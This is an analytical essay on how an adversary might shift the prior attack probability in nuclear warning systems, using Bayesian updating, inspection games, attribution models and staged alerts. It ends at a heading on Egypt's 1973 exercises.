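# How an adversary can manipulate the attack probability a warning system assumes

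## How an assumed attack rate changes the meaning of an alarm

A nuclear attack warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that is meant to alert a government to incoming missiles minutes before they arrive. Its sensors sometimes give false alarms and can miss real missiles, so the people who read them combine each signal with an earlier estimate of how likely an attack was. That estimate is low in quiet years and high during a confrontation. An opponent can help to change it without tampering with the sensors, and this is easier when the defender revises the estimate by a predictable procedure.

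Suppose a satellite picks up a short infrared flare over a foreign missile field when the two governments have no quarrel and the radars show nothing. The duty crew will probably take the flare for sunlight on high cloud and ask the ground station to check. If the same flare appears on the third day of a confrontation, after the other side has sent its submarines to sea and broken off talks, a competent crew will take it far more seriously. Neither crew has made a mistake. They interpret the flare differently because they had different beliefs about how likely an attack was before they saw it.

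### Bayes' rule and the basic terms

The *assumed attack rate*, which statisticians call a prior, is the probability of attack that a defender assigns to a period before looking at the current sensor signal. The defender then updates it using the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the signal is under attack than without one. The updated probability of attack is called the *posterior*.

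The arithmetic is simplest in odds, where a probability $p$ becomes $p/(1-p)$. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of the method, writes Bayes' theorem as R = PL in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. The revised odds (R) equal the prior odds (P) times the likelihood ratio (L). His example is a report that foreign troops have moved to a border. If the analyst thinks such a move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2. An analyst who started at even odds of war now has odds of two to one. One who started at one to a thousand now has odds of two to a thousand, and can reasonably take no immediate action.

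A *false alarm* is an alarm without an attack, and a *missed detection* is an attack without an alarm. Textbooks usually call these Type I and Type II errors, respectively, but *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis on the American warning system, reverses the numbers, so the plain names are less ambiguous.

Engineers describe a sensor by its probability of detection and its probability of false alarm, which are the chances of a signal when an attack is and isn't under way. A crew that sees a signal needs to know the chance that an attack is under way, and no amount of engineering data can give it that without a prior, the probability of attack assumed before the signal. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019), a paper on radar, notes that the need to assume a prior has been controversial. People who object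 to assuming one often do so implicitly when they leave it out of the calculation. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives an example from the search for extraterrestrial life, in which ten signals in a million are artificial and an algorithm misjudges one signal in a thousand of either kind. The algorithm will flag about ten artificial signals and about a thousand natural ones, so a flagged signal has only about a 1% chance of being artificial, even though the algorithm judges 99.9% of signals correctly. That chance falls as the target gets rarer, and in mass surveillance the chance that a flagged person is a real target decays toward zero, according to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025).

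A posterior does nothing until somebody acts on it. The *action threshold* is the posterior at which the defender takes a given step, and different steps deserve different thresholds. If acting during a real attack saves $S$ and acting for nothing costs $C$, then acting pays on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+S}$$

A *protective response* is a reversible step such as dispersing forces or raising readiness. Bombers that take off to escape destruction can return to base, so $C$ is modest, whereas a launched missile cannot return. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies for responding to a missile attack on the United States and based the choice partly on the reliability of the warning information.

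### An example detector

This example uses a fictitious detector, with invented figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The detector divides the day into 100 windows and gives a strong alarm, a weak alarm or no alarm in each.

| Signal in a window | Probability if there is an attack | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alarm | 60% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
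| Weak alarm | 39% | 1 in 1,000 | 390 |
| No alarm | 1% | about 99.9% | about 0.01 |

By most standards this is an excellent instrument. It misses one attack in a hundred. When there is no attack, it gives a weak alarm about once every ten days and a strong one about once every 27 years.

Suppose the system assumes an attack rate of 1 in 100,000 per window in calm times. A weak alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 390, from roughly 0.00001 to 0.0039, which gives a posterior of 0.39%. Equivalently, among 100 million calm windows, 1,000 contain an attack and 390 of those produce a weak alarm, while the windows without an attack produce about 100,000 weak alarms. A strong alarm raises the odds to 6 to 1, a posterior of 86%.

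In a crisis the defender raises the assumed attack rate to 1 in 100, so the odds of an attack before any alarm are 1 to 99. A weak alarm raises them to about 3.9 to 1, which makes the probability of an attack 80%.

| Assumed attack rate per window | Posterior after no alarm | After a weak alarm | After a strong alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | 0.00001% | 0.39% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% | 28% | 99.8% |
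| 1 in 100 (crisis) | 0.01% | 80% | 99.98% |

If a needless protective response does as much harm as a timely one prevents, the defender should respond when the probability of attack is above 50%. With that threshold, the defender acts on strong alarms in both settings, but on weak alarms only in a crisis. At an assumed attack rate of 1 in 391, a weak alarm raises the probability of attack to exactly 50%. Anyone who can move the defender's estimate from one side of that rate to the other can therefore change whether the defender acts on a weak alarm, without altering the detector or the threshold.

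The shift from calm to crisis multiplies the odds of attack by about 1,000, while a weak alarm multiplies them by 390. So in this example a political judgement, which nobody can calibrate on a test range, changes the odds more than a reading from a well-tested instrument.

Both rates are far too high to be realistic. At 100 windows a day, the calm rate implies an attack about every 1,000 days and the crisis rate implies one a day. A defender who expected one attack in a thousand years would assume a probability of about 1 in 36.5 million per window, and even a strong alarm would raise the posterior to only 1.6%. With realistic numbers, the posterior depends more strongly on the prior.

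### Where the assumption enters nuclear warning

Public descriptions of the American warning system mostly concern the Cold War and the decades just after it, and present procedures are largely secret. Even the current rebuilding of US nuclear command and control has received less scholarly attention than the new weapons, according to *On the Precipice* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on artificial intelligence in that programme. The older accounts are detailed enough to show three places where the system used an assumed attack rate, though hardly ever as an explicit number.

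In Marsh's account, satellites first detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then look for the object itself. Ground-station computers analyse the signals and pass messages to the command posts. Requiring two different physical effects, which the field calls dual phenomenology, is meant to keep a natural event from being mistaken for a launch. As RAND points out, the cross-check does not catch errors that arise outside both sensor systems, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, indicated missiles that did not exist. Marsh also observes that reducing false alarms increases missed launches, and vice versa. Whoever sets a sensor's sensitivity is therefore already making an assumption, knowingly or not, about how often real launches will occur among the flares and reflections.

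NORAD staff then check any indication of a launch. They call the sensor site to confirm it, compare the object with the catalogue of objects already in orbit, check for solar activity and ask the intelligence centre about anything relevant, such as a scheduled test launch. Duty officers review the data in a *missile display conference*. If they don't rule out the threat, NORAD's commander convenes a *threat assessment conference* with more senior people, who can already order protective steps such as preparing bombers for take-off. A high-confidence assessment leads to a *missile attack conference*, which includes the president.

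Figures in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), who studied the risk of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, show the scale of the filtering. From 1977 to 1983 there were between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, at most two threat assessment conferences a year, and no missile attack conference. A year could have two false alarms or two hundred, depending on which conferences are counted, and researchers have disagreed about which to count. Marsh excludes the routine displays and criticises earlier modellers who included them. The choice affects any estimate of a likelihood ratio, because the false-alarm probability is its denominator.

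Rules for judging evidence of an attack show most clearly that the prior can change. Barrett and colleagues liken strategic intelligence, meaning estimates of what the opponent is likely to do, to a Bayesian prior that NORAD combined with satellite and radar data. They quote the Brookings scholar Bruce Blair, who said that NORAD in effect gave satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight and accepted any two of the three as grounds for high confidence. In quiet times, satellites and radars therefore both had to indicate an attack. In a crisis, strategic intelligence already counted as one of the two, so a single false alarm from either kind of sensor could be enough. Blair also said that in a crisis NORAD would have counted the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive indication of attack, so a breakdown could have counted as a detection. Russian procedures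 seem to have loosened similarly on high alert, when the satellite signal could matter less and crews could pass on a missile-attack signal from radar data alone, though perhaps with stricter criteria for identifying targets.

This arrangement is cruder than Bayes' rule because it has two settings instead of a continuous scale. But as with the example detector, a weak alarm suffices in one setting and not in the other. Peacetime experience is therefore weak evidence of how the system would behave on its other setting. In *The Effects of Warning on Strategic Stability*, Blair and Steinbruner (1991) make the related complaint that the safety standards that had evolved for improbable disasters covered only peacetime nuclear operations, not the conditions of an advanced crisis.

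Crews also bring their own expectations, which can affect both the prior and their judgment of the evidence, although the formula treats these as separate factors. Zlotnick found that an analyst's opinion of a report depends on how plausible he finds its contents. In 1962 some analysts discounted Cuban refugees' reports of missile-like objects near Havana, and Zlotnick suggests they did so because they could not believe the Soviet Union would be foolish enough to send missiles there. A low prior then counts twice, first in the starting odds and again when analysts discount evidence that might have raised those odds.

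Finally, leaders themselves hold something close to an assumed attack rate. RAND's *Perception and Strategic Warning* describes strategic warning as a perception among a nation's top leaders that an opponent may launch a nuclear attack. Marsh thought the assumed rate would be very low in peacetime, when a surprise attack is practically unimaginable, and that operators and presidents might hesitate in the face of a real one. Barrett and colleagues cite the opposite worry about crises, in which leaders may be more disposed to launch on apparently credible indicators. Marsh calculated that a president would have 14 to 21 minutes to decide after the warning of an attack by land-based missiles, and between zero and three minutes after a launch from a submarine near the coast. That leaves little time to collect further evidence, so the decision depends a good deal on what the leader already believed.

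### When the attack rate is itself uncertain

In practice, much of the defender's uncertainty is about the attack rates in calm and in crisis and which of them applies, which this section has so far treated as known. Data will not settle these questions. When Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance that leaders would launch on a mistaken attack warning, they had only one historical case from low-tension periods, the Norwegian research rocket that Russian warning crews took for a possible missile in 1995. They had no cases from crises, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

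Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck took up this problem in the mid-1990s. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* they define probability as a degree of belief, and they accept that with so small a base of evidence the figures may be "fuzzy". They ask how to treat uncertainty *about* the probabilities without abandoning the logic of probability. Their answer is to update in two stages. The defender starts with several fundamental hypotheses about the underlying situation, and each hypothesis has its own attack rate. When a signal arrives, the defender first revises the probabilities of the hypotheses, and then revises the probability of attack under each hypothesis. The overall posterior is the average of the second set of figures, weighted by the first:

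$$P(\text{attack}\mid s)=\sum_i P(H_i\mid s)\,P(\text{attack}\mid s,H_i)$$

The example detector shows why the first stage is necessary. Suppose the defender assigns 99% probability to the situation being calm, with an attack rate of 1 in 100,000, and 1% to the opponent preparing to strike, with a rate of 1 in 100. A weak alarm then occurs. Its probability per window is about 0.10% under the calm hypothesis and 0.49% under the other, so it is evidence about the situation as well as about this window. It raises the probability that the opponent is preparing to strike from 1% to 4.7%. In the second stage, the defender calculates the probability of an attack given the alarm under each hypothesis, which is 0.39% if the situation is calm and 80% if the opponent is preparing to strike. The average, weighted by the updated probabilities of the hypotheses, is 4.1%. A defender who skipped the first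 stage and kept the old weights of 99% and 1% would wrongly get 1.2%.

For a single alarm, averaging the two attack rates beforehand, to about 0.011%, and applying Bayes' rule once gives the same 4.1%. The two-stage calculation becomes useful at the next signal. If the first alarm remains unexplained, the revised weights carry over, and the assumed attack rate for the next window is 0.048%, more than four times what it was. A second weak alarm then gives a 16% probability of attack, a third 43% and a fourth 68%, which is past the threshold for a protective response. A defender who went back to 0.011% each time would get 4.1% for each of the four alarms. If the crew establishes that the first alarm was false, the probability of the hypothesis with the higher attack rate falls back to just under 1%, because this detector's false alarms are equally common under both hypotheses.

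The two-stage method is thus already an *adjustment rule*, a fixed or learned procedure that raises or lowers the assumed attack rate as circumstances change. It is principled, but it assumes that the alarms are independent given the hypothesis. A faulty chip can violate that assumption, because it can produce four alarms as easily as one.

A later model, in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018), deals with part of that difficulty. It separates an adversary's underlying intentions and capabilities, which it treats as fixed during a crisis, from the state of the crisis, which changes from one period to the next. Each signal updates the estimates of both and of its source's credibility, so several reports from one doubtful source do not count as several confirmations.

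Blum and Paté-Cornell illustrate this with the ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. On 26 November, American naval intelligence was certain that the Japanese carriers were in home waters, but it then intercepted nothing more from them. Some reports treated the silence as an absence of news. But an earlier American study had concluded that a force bound for Hawaii would do its utmost to avoid detection, so silence was more likely on some courses than on others and should have changed the estimate. The exercise is retrospective and uses many subjective inputs, and Blum and Paté-Cornell claim only that such reasoning might have given decision makers valuable information.

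In their model, the analyst's decision to warn does not affect how the adversary's plans develop, but an adversary that has studied the defender's rule for adjusting the assumed attack rate can plan around it. It can stage alerts, appearing to prepare for an attack it does not intend to launch on that occasion, until the defender discounts the next alert. It can wait until the rule has lowered the assumed attack rate, and then attack. Or it can feign a crisis, threatening the defender to raise the rate until a weak and quite possibly false alarm is enough to trigger a response.

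## Deciding whether the attack rate can be treated as a fixed number

A defender cannot always estimate the probability of an attack by counting past attacks, the way a forecaster can estimate the probability of rain by counting wet days. Rain doesn't depend on how people prepare for it, but an opponent may be watching how the defender responds to alarms and choosing accordingly. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after Crusoe, who behaved as though he were alone on his island until he found a footprint in the sand and started fortifying his house.

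Tsebelis compares someone without an umbrella deciding whether to go out with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed. Each can list the four possible outcomes, weight them by the probability of rain or of a police patrol, and choose the option with the better average. For the driver, this calculation implies that a higher fine will reduce speeding, which was the accepted conclusion in the economics of crime. But the calculation is valid only if the state of the world doesn't depend on what the chooser does. That is true of rain but not of police officers, who enforce the law when people break it and relax when people obey.

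### The police and the public

Tsebelis makes four assumptions about what the two sides want. Drivers prefer to speed when the police are absent and to obey the speed limit when they are present. The police prefer to enforce the law when drivers speed and not to enforce it when everyone obeys.

If the police always enforce the speed limit, drivers stop speeding. The police then stop enforcing it, drivers speed again, and the police return. A player's *best response* is the choice that serves them best given what the other player does, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices that are all best responses to each other. No pair of pure strategies (definite choices) is an equilibrium here, because one side always wants to change. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side chooses with fixed probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options.

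The probabilities follow from that indifference. Let $C$ be what the police waste by patrolling among law-abiding drivers and $S$ what they gain by patrolling when drivers speed. Let $G$ be a driver's gain from speeding with no police about and $L$ the loss from speeding when the police are there, both compared with keeping to the limit. In this notation, which is simpler than Tsebelis's own, the equilibrium is

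$$\text{rate of speeding}=\frac{C}{C+S},\qquad \text{rate of enforcement}=\frac{G}{G+L}$$

The fine appears only in $L$, and $L$ appears only in the rate of enforcement, so raising the fine reduces how often the police enforce but doesn't change the rate of speeding. If $G$ and $L$ are equal, the police enforce half the time, and if the fine makes $L$ four times $G$, they enforce a fifth of the time. Drivers may slow down at first, but when the police notice that patrols catch fewer people, they cut back the patrols and drivers speed up again. Tsebelis shows that rewards for good behaviour also leave the rate of speeding unchanged. A government that wants less speeding has to change the payoffs of the police, for example by making patrols cheaper.

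In his account, the result holds even if nobody solves these equations. The same frequencies emerge when both sides move toward whichever option has worked better so far and, as a limit, when each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs. The second explanation is more plausible for governments, which presumably do not decide at random whether to go to war. In that version, the opponent has private reasons that vary from one occasion to the next, and the "mixture" is the defender's uncertainty about them.

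### The same reasoning applied to alarms

An *endogenous attack rate* is one that depends on the defender's own rule, because the attacker reacts to it. The formula for speeding carries over almost unchanged. $C/(C+S)$ is also the action threshold, and police with no other information are indifferent about patrolling exactly when the probability of speeding equals it. A defender has an alarm to go on as well, so the posterior has to equal the threshold instead. Bayes' rule run backwards gives the attack rate at which this happens:

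$$\text{attack odds}=\frac{\text{threshold odds}}{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

A weak alarm from the example detector has a likelihood ratio of 390, so at a 50% threshold the attack odds are 1 to 390, or 0.26% per window. At a 90% threshold they are 9 to 390, or 2.3%, so the more reluctant defender faces about nine times as many attacks.

The rate settles there because of how a defender with a 50% threshold responds to other rates. If the opponent attacks less than 0.26% of the time, the defender acts only on strong alarms, which leaves 40% of attacks unanswered and makes attacking attractive. If the opponent attacks more often than that, the defender also acts on every weak alarm and so answers 99% of attacks, which makes attacking no longer worthwhile.

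The other half of the equilibrium is how often the defender acts. Suppose that an attacker gains 3 from an unanswered attack and loses 1 from an answered one, while holding back is worth 0. If the defender answers a share $a$ of attacks, an attack is worth $3(1-a)-a$ on average, which is zero when $a$ is 75%. Strong alarms accompany 60% of attacks, so a defender who acts on all of them still needs another 15 percentage points from the weak alarms, which accompany 39%:

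$$0.60+0.39\,w=0.75\quad\Rightarrow\quad w\approx 38.5\%$$

The defender acts on every strong alarm and on 38.5% of weak ones. As in the police game, the defender's payoffs determine the attack rate, and the attacker's payoffs determine how often the defender responds. If the attacker's gain from an unanswered attack rises from 3 to 9, the defender has to answer 90% of attacks, which means acting on 77% of weak alarms, but the attack rate stays at 0.26%.

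If the designer of a warning system estimates the attack rate from quiet years and then writes a new rule around it, that estimate describes how the opponent behaved under the old rule and may not hold under the new one.

### When an unanswered warning is worth nothing to the opponent

At 100 windows a day, an attack probability of 0.26% per window means an attack about every four days on average. No realistic choice of windows would make the formula a plausible forecast for two nuclear powers in peacetime, because the argument assumes that the adversary gains by attacking once the defender stops responding, which may not be true.

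If a state expects devastating retaliation whether or not the defender acts on the warning, an attack after an ignored warning is worth, say, −100 to it instead of 3. No rule for handling alarms can make that state want to attack, so its attack rate is always zero and both sides have a stable pure strategy. Tsebelis describes a different case in economic sanctions. If the penalty hurts the target country less than defiance benefits it, the country always defies and the other side doesn't impose the penalty. In regulation, he notes that some firms may break the rules and risk going to court. The military counterpart is a government that would attack even if it were sure the defender would act on the warning.

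| Opponent's situation | Attack pays if unanswered | Attack pays if answered | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects devastating retaliation in any case | No | No | Zero, whatever the rule |
| Gains only if the defender fails to respond | Yes | No | Depends on the rule |
| Prefers war now to holding back | Yes | Yes | High, whatever the rule |
| Launches by accident or without authority | No choice involved | No choice involved | Fixed, like rain, but poorly known |

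Assigning a nuclear situation to a row takes judgement and depends on what the opponent believes about the defender's forces. Two large nuclear powers in a calm year, each with missile submarines that a first strike would probably miss, are close to the top row. Most of the remaining risk then comes from the bottom row, and a fixed attack rate is the right kind of assumption. The opponent's own false alarms are harder to place in a row, because its crews also assume an attack rate, and the defender's protective responses may raise it.

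The police game applies to the second row, which describes a defender whose bombers, silo-based missiles or leaders survive only if somebody acts on the warning. This row probably describes states with small arsenals better than those with large ones. A defender with submarines at sea can also fall in this row if the opponent thinks it could destroy the leadership before anyone gave the order to retaliate. The row can also cover an opponent considering something well short of a full nuclear attack, such as blinding a satellite, for which it doesn't expect devastating retaliation.

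A crisis can move the same two governments down the table within days, because it changes the value of waiting. Suppose the attacker with a gain of 3 and a loss of 1 now fears that the other side will strike first, and so expects to lose 0.5 by waiting. It is indifferent between attacking and waiting when the defender answers 87.5% of attacks, which requires acting on about 71% of weak alarms. If it expects to lose more than 1 by waiting, it prefers to attack even if the defender answers every attack, so the rule can limit the damage but can't prevent the attack.

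A defender who doesn't know which row applies can give each one a weight, as in the two-stage updating that Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck proposed. But the defender has to derive the second row's attack rate by analyzing their own rule, and can enter the rates in the other rows as constants. An opponent in the top row can still have reasons to manipulate the assumed rate, since responding when no attack is coming harms the defender.

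### Objections to the police game

Two political scientists criticized Tsebelis's argument the following year in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), which also includes his reply. William Bianco thought the game should be a repeated one. Police and public could then reach a tacit deal in which the public obeys as long as the police don't inspect, so the public avoids penalties and the police avoid the cost of patrols. Higher penalties make such a deal easier to sustain, so they can reduce crime after all. Tsebelis replied that such deals are unrealistic outside small towns with few officers.

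His reply works for traffic, but there are only a handful of nuclear powers. Their governments have watched each other's forces for decades, and could quite conceivably reach an understanding that each will keep its forces quiet while the other does. In the nuclear case, however, Bianco's argument lacks a usable punishment. The deal holds because a cheat faces closer inspection afterwards, and a state that has just carried out a successful nuclear attack may not care how alert its victim will be next year. So repetition probably matters more for staged alerts and other moves that both sides survive than for the attack itself.

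Peter Ordeshook objected that two-person games are not enough and alleged technical errors. At least one of Tsebelis's general claims is too broad: that a two-player game with no equilibrium in pure strategies has exactly one in mixed strategies. If drivers can speed in either a red car or a blue one, and the two options are otherwise identical, there are infinitely many equilibria, because any split between the cars will do. The total rate of speeding is the same in all of them, so the error doesn't affect the result for the police game.

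A more damaging criticism is that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that it fails when the policy-maker moves first, which is why a defender may gain by committing to a rule in advance. Even when the two sides move simultaneously, it holds only if they choose among separate options and the changes in payoffs are small enough. In the example detector, it fails abruptly. When the attacker's gain is 3, raising its loss from 1 to 1.5 leaves the attack rate unchanged and only makes the defender act on fewer weak alarms. If the loss is raised to 3, the defender needs to answer only half of all attacks, which it can do by acting on strong alarms alone. It then ignores weak alarms, and the attack rate falls by a factor of about 1,500, to 1 in 600,001, where the defender is indifferent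 about acting on strong alarms.

Real attackers can also choose how large an attack to make. Someone choosing from a continuous range may respond to a harsher penalty by attacking a little less, which isn't possible when the only options are speeding and not speeding. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt the police game with payoffs taken from empirical studies and concluded that severity may affect offending. Earlier, *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) had reproduced Tsebelis's original result in a model where both sides have incomplete information and in another with more than two strategies.

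Field data haven't settled the matter. In 1989 Tsebelis cited a review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter, and he counted this as indirect support. The support is weak, because one would also expect inconclusive studies if penalties had a modest, hard-to-measure effect.

### Inspection games in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the payoffs, which removes much of the ambiguity. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes a study in which 196 people at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz, then played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Two members of each group could steal from each other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other two could each spend 5 points to inspect one of the potential thieves,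 and received 10 for catching a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. The penalty rose after 15 rounds in one experiment and fell in the other.

With these payoffs, people steal half the time in the mixed equilibrium under either penalty, but inspection falls from 83% to 20% when the penalty rises. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds, and the first experiment's range comes before the second's.

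| Penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 50% | 54–66%, 64–72% | 83% | 48–56%, 54–64% |
| 25 points | 50% | 33–46%, 44–52% | 20% | 31–40%, 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis's theorem predicts and the simple economics of crime does not. But inspection fell much less than the theorem predicts, and theft fell too, by more than inspection did. Many of the thieves also made poor decisions. At the inspection rates of the first experiment, stealing under the high penalty lost them about 3 to 5 points on average, yet they still stole in over a third of cases. Rauhut and Junker reproduced the pattern in a simulation whose agents' decisions were about half calculation and half random noise.

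*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same mixed result and adds that players learned only slowly. Its data apparently come from the same 196 people, so the two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence.

A later experiment comes closer to testing whether a reluctant defender faces more attacks. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) varied the inspectors' incentives in a game with 200 subjects. When the reward for inspecting was larger, which corresponds to a lower action threshold, theft fell, as the theory predicts. Inspections also increased, which the theory does not predict, because the equilibrium inspection rate should depend only on the thieves' payoffs.

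The direction of these effects is a more reliable guide for warning systems than their size. People in the laboratory responded both to their own incentives and to their opponent's. They also got feedback after every round, while governments get almost none about how an opponent would have reacted to a different rule. It would be equally rash to expect the opponent to be indifferent because a system acts on exactly 38.5% of weak alarms, to assume that the opponent ignores the rule, or to assume that it never attacks when its expected payoff from attacking is negative.

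### Several possible attackers

Ordeshook's complaint about two-person games applies especially to a defender with more than one potential enemy. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models this case. It focuses on cyberattacks, but the model's structure is general. At most one of several attackers gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then sees a signal that may be a false alarm, miss an attack, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender gains by retaliating against the guilty party and loses by retaliating against an innocent one.

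An attacker in this model strikes if its benefit, measured against the cost of suffering retaliation, exceeds

$$x_i^*=\sum_s(\pi_i^s-\pi_0^s)\,r_i^s$$

Here $\pi_i^s$ is the probability of signal $s$ if attacker $i$ strikes, $\pi_0^s$ is its probability if nobody does, and $r_i^s$ is the probability that the defender responds to that signal by retaliating against $i$. The sum is the extra risk of retaliation that the attack creates. An attacker who might face retaliation over a false alarm anyway has less to lose by attacking.

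If one attacker becomes more aggressive, a defender who detects an attack is more inclined to blame that attacker and less inclined to blame the others. The others then face less retaliation for any given attack, so they attack more as well. An attacker who looks harmless next to a notorious rival therefore has an incentive to hide behind it. Baliga and colleagues cite the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, where according to American authorities Russian military intelligence routed a cyberattack through North Korean addresses. In 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq, the Defense Department at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks that came through Abu Dhabi. The intruders were two teenagers in San Francisco and a third in Israel.

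Missiles launched from a known field are easy to attribute, but a missile launched from a submarine may not be, and interference with a satellite or a warning computer is even harder to attribute. A defender that raises its assumed attack rate for one country in a crisis should therefore consider how the change affects its treatment of ambiguous signals from everyone else.

Better detection can make matters worse in this model. One worked example has two attackers, no false alarms, and a defender that retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure of the culprit. Attacker 1's attacks produce signal 1 two thirds of the time and otherwise go undetected. Attacker 2's attacks produce signal 1, signal 2 or no signal with equal probability. In equilibrium, attacker 1 attacks at 80% of its opportunities and attacker 2 at 50%. The defender retaliates after either signal, because signal 1 comes from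 attacker 1 with 76% probability and signal 2 comes only from attacker 2.

Now suppose that an improved sensor detects the attacks by attacker 1 that it used to miss, but registers them as signal 2. The defender can no longer identify the attacker from signal 2 with 75% confidence, so it stops retaliating after that signal. Attacker 2 then has no retaliation to fear and attacks at every opportunity. This makes signal 1 ambiguous too, so the defender stops retaliating after it as well, and attacker 1 also attacks whenever it can. Deterrence has collapsed even though the sensor now detects every attack by attacker 1.

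Detection that also identifies the culprit always helps in the model, and so does reducing false alarms. But improving a signal that is already strong enough to act on can backfire, even with a single attacker. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, a signal appears in 75% of attacks and 25% of quiet periods, and the defender must be 50% sure of an attack before acting. The equilibrium attack rate is 25%. An upgrade that turns a third of the signals seen during attacks into certain identifications raises the attack rate to 33%. The defender still has to act on some of the remaining ambiguous signals to deter the attacker, but these are now weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3, so it will act on them only if attacks are more common.

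The example detector behaves the same way. Suppose an upgrade makes a third of its weak detections strong, so that 73% of attacks set off a strong alarm and 26% a weak one, with no change in false alarms. The likelihood ratio of a weak alarm falls from 390 to 260, and the equilibrium attack rate at a 50% threshold rises from 0.26% to 0.38%. If the engineers raise the share of strong alarms slightly further, to 76%, the defender can answer the necessary 75% of attacks by acting on strong alarms alone, and the attack rate drops below one in 700,000. Halving the weak false alarms in the original detector would be safer, because it doubles the likelihood ratio of a weak alarm and halves the attack rate without first raising it.

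## Recognising alerts staged to wear a defender down

Repeated alerts, whether or not an opponent staged them, can weaken a defender's response in three ways. The defender may lower the assumed attack rate because no attack followed earlier alerts, which can be a sound inference. People may also respond less than the warnings' record of accuracy justifies, which is *warning fatigue*. Or the defender may still believe in the danger as much as before but respond less because each response uses up money, sleep and the goodwill of reservists' employers.

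When needless responses become more harmful, the defender needs a higher probability of attack before it acts, even if its estimate of that probability stays the same. In the example detector's crisis setting, with an assumed attack rate of 1%, a weak alarm gives a posterior probability of just under 80%. If a needless response comes to do four times as much harm as a timely one prevents, the threshold for acting rises from 50% to 80%, so the defender ignores the weak alarm.

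| Effect of repeated alerts | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Justified cut in the assumed rate | Written estimates fall. The response drops most where alerts have most often been false, and recovers when accuracy improves. |
| Warning fatigue | The response drops as alerts accumulate, even where most of them have been accurate. |
| Cost of responding | Estimates hold steady. Cheap steps continue while expensive ones stop, and people argue about money or exhaustion. |

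To distinguish these cases, a log must record more than whether the crew responded. It must also include the probability of attack the crew assigned at the time, the steps the crew took, the resources those steps used, and how the alert ended.

### A rule that thirteen alerts can defeat

Suppose an adjustment rule starts with an assumed attack rate of 1% and cuts it by a tenth after each alert that ends without an attack. For simplicity, each alert lasts one window of the example detector.

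| Uneventful alerts so far | Assumed attack rate | Posterior after a weak alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.59% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.35% | 58% |
| 12 | 0.28% | 52% |
| 13 | 0.25% | 49.8% |

After 13 alerts, a weak alarm no longer reaches the 50% threshold. The defender still acts on strong alarms, but the share of attacks it would answer has dropped from 99% to 60%. The attacker from the previous section gains 3 from an unanswered attack and loses 1 from an answered one, so its average gain from attacking has risen from −0.96 before the first alert to +0.6 after the thirteenth.

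The rule is defensible. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that the opponent is serious rather than bluffing, and that a serious opponent has a 10% chance of attacking on any given alert. The attack rate is then 1%. An alert is certain to end quietly if the opponent is bluffing and 90% likely to if the opponent is serious, so by Bayes' theorem each quiet alert multiplies the odds that the opponent is serious by 0.9. After 13 quiet alerts, the attack rate is 0.27%, close to the rule's 0.25%.

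The calculation depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that past and future alerts are draws from the same process, so their order carries no information. This is often reasonable for false alarms caused by sunlight on cloud, but it is wrong when the opponent decides which alert will be the last.

Imagine an opponent that has worked out when the rule fails and means to attack on the fourteenth alert. It is certain to stay quiet for the first 13, just as a bluffer is, so the quiet alerts are no evidence against it. Suppose the defender had given this patient opponent a 1% chance at the outset, alongside 10% for the impatient kind and 89% for a bluffer. After 13 quiet alerts, the probability of an attack on the fourteenth is 1.4%, higher than the 1% the defender started from, and a weak alarm gives a posterior of 84%. So even a slight suspicion of a patient opponent cancels the whole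 of the cut. The defender also knows which alert to worry about, since it can work out from its own rule when the threshold will fail. (Whether 13 staged alerts would repay their cost depends on the opponent's budget, which comes up under "Working out how an opponent would exploit a given rule".)

### Egypt's exercises and the war of 1973

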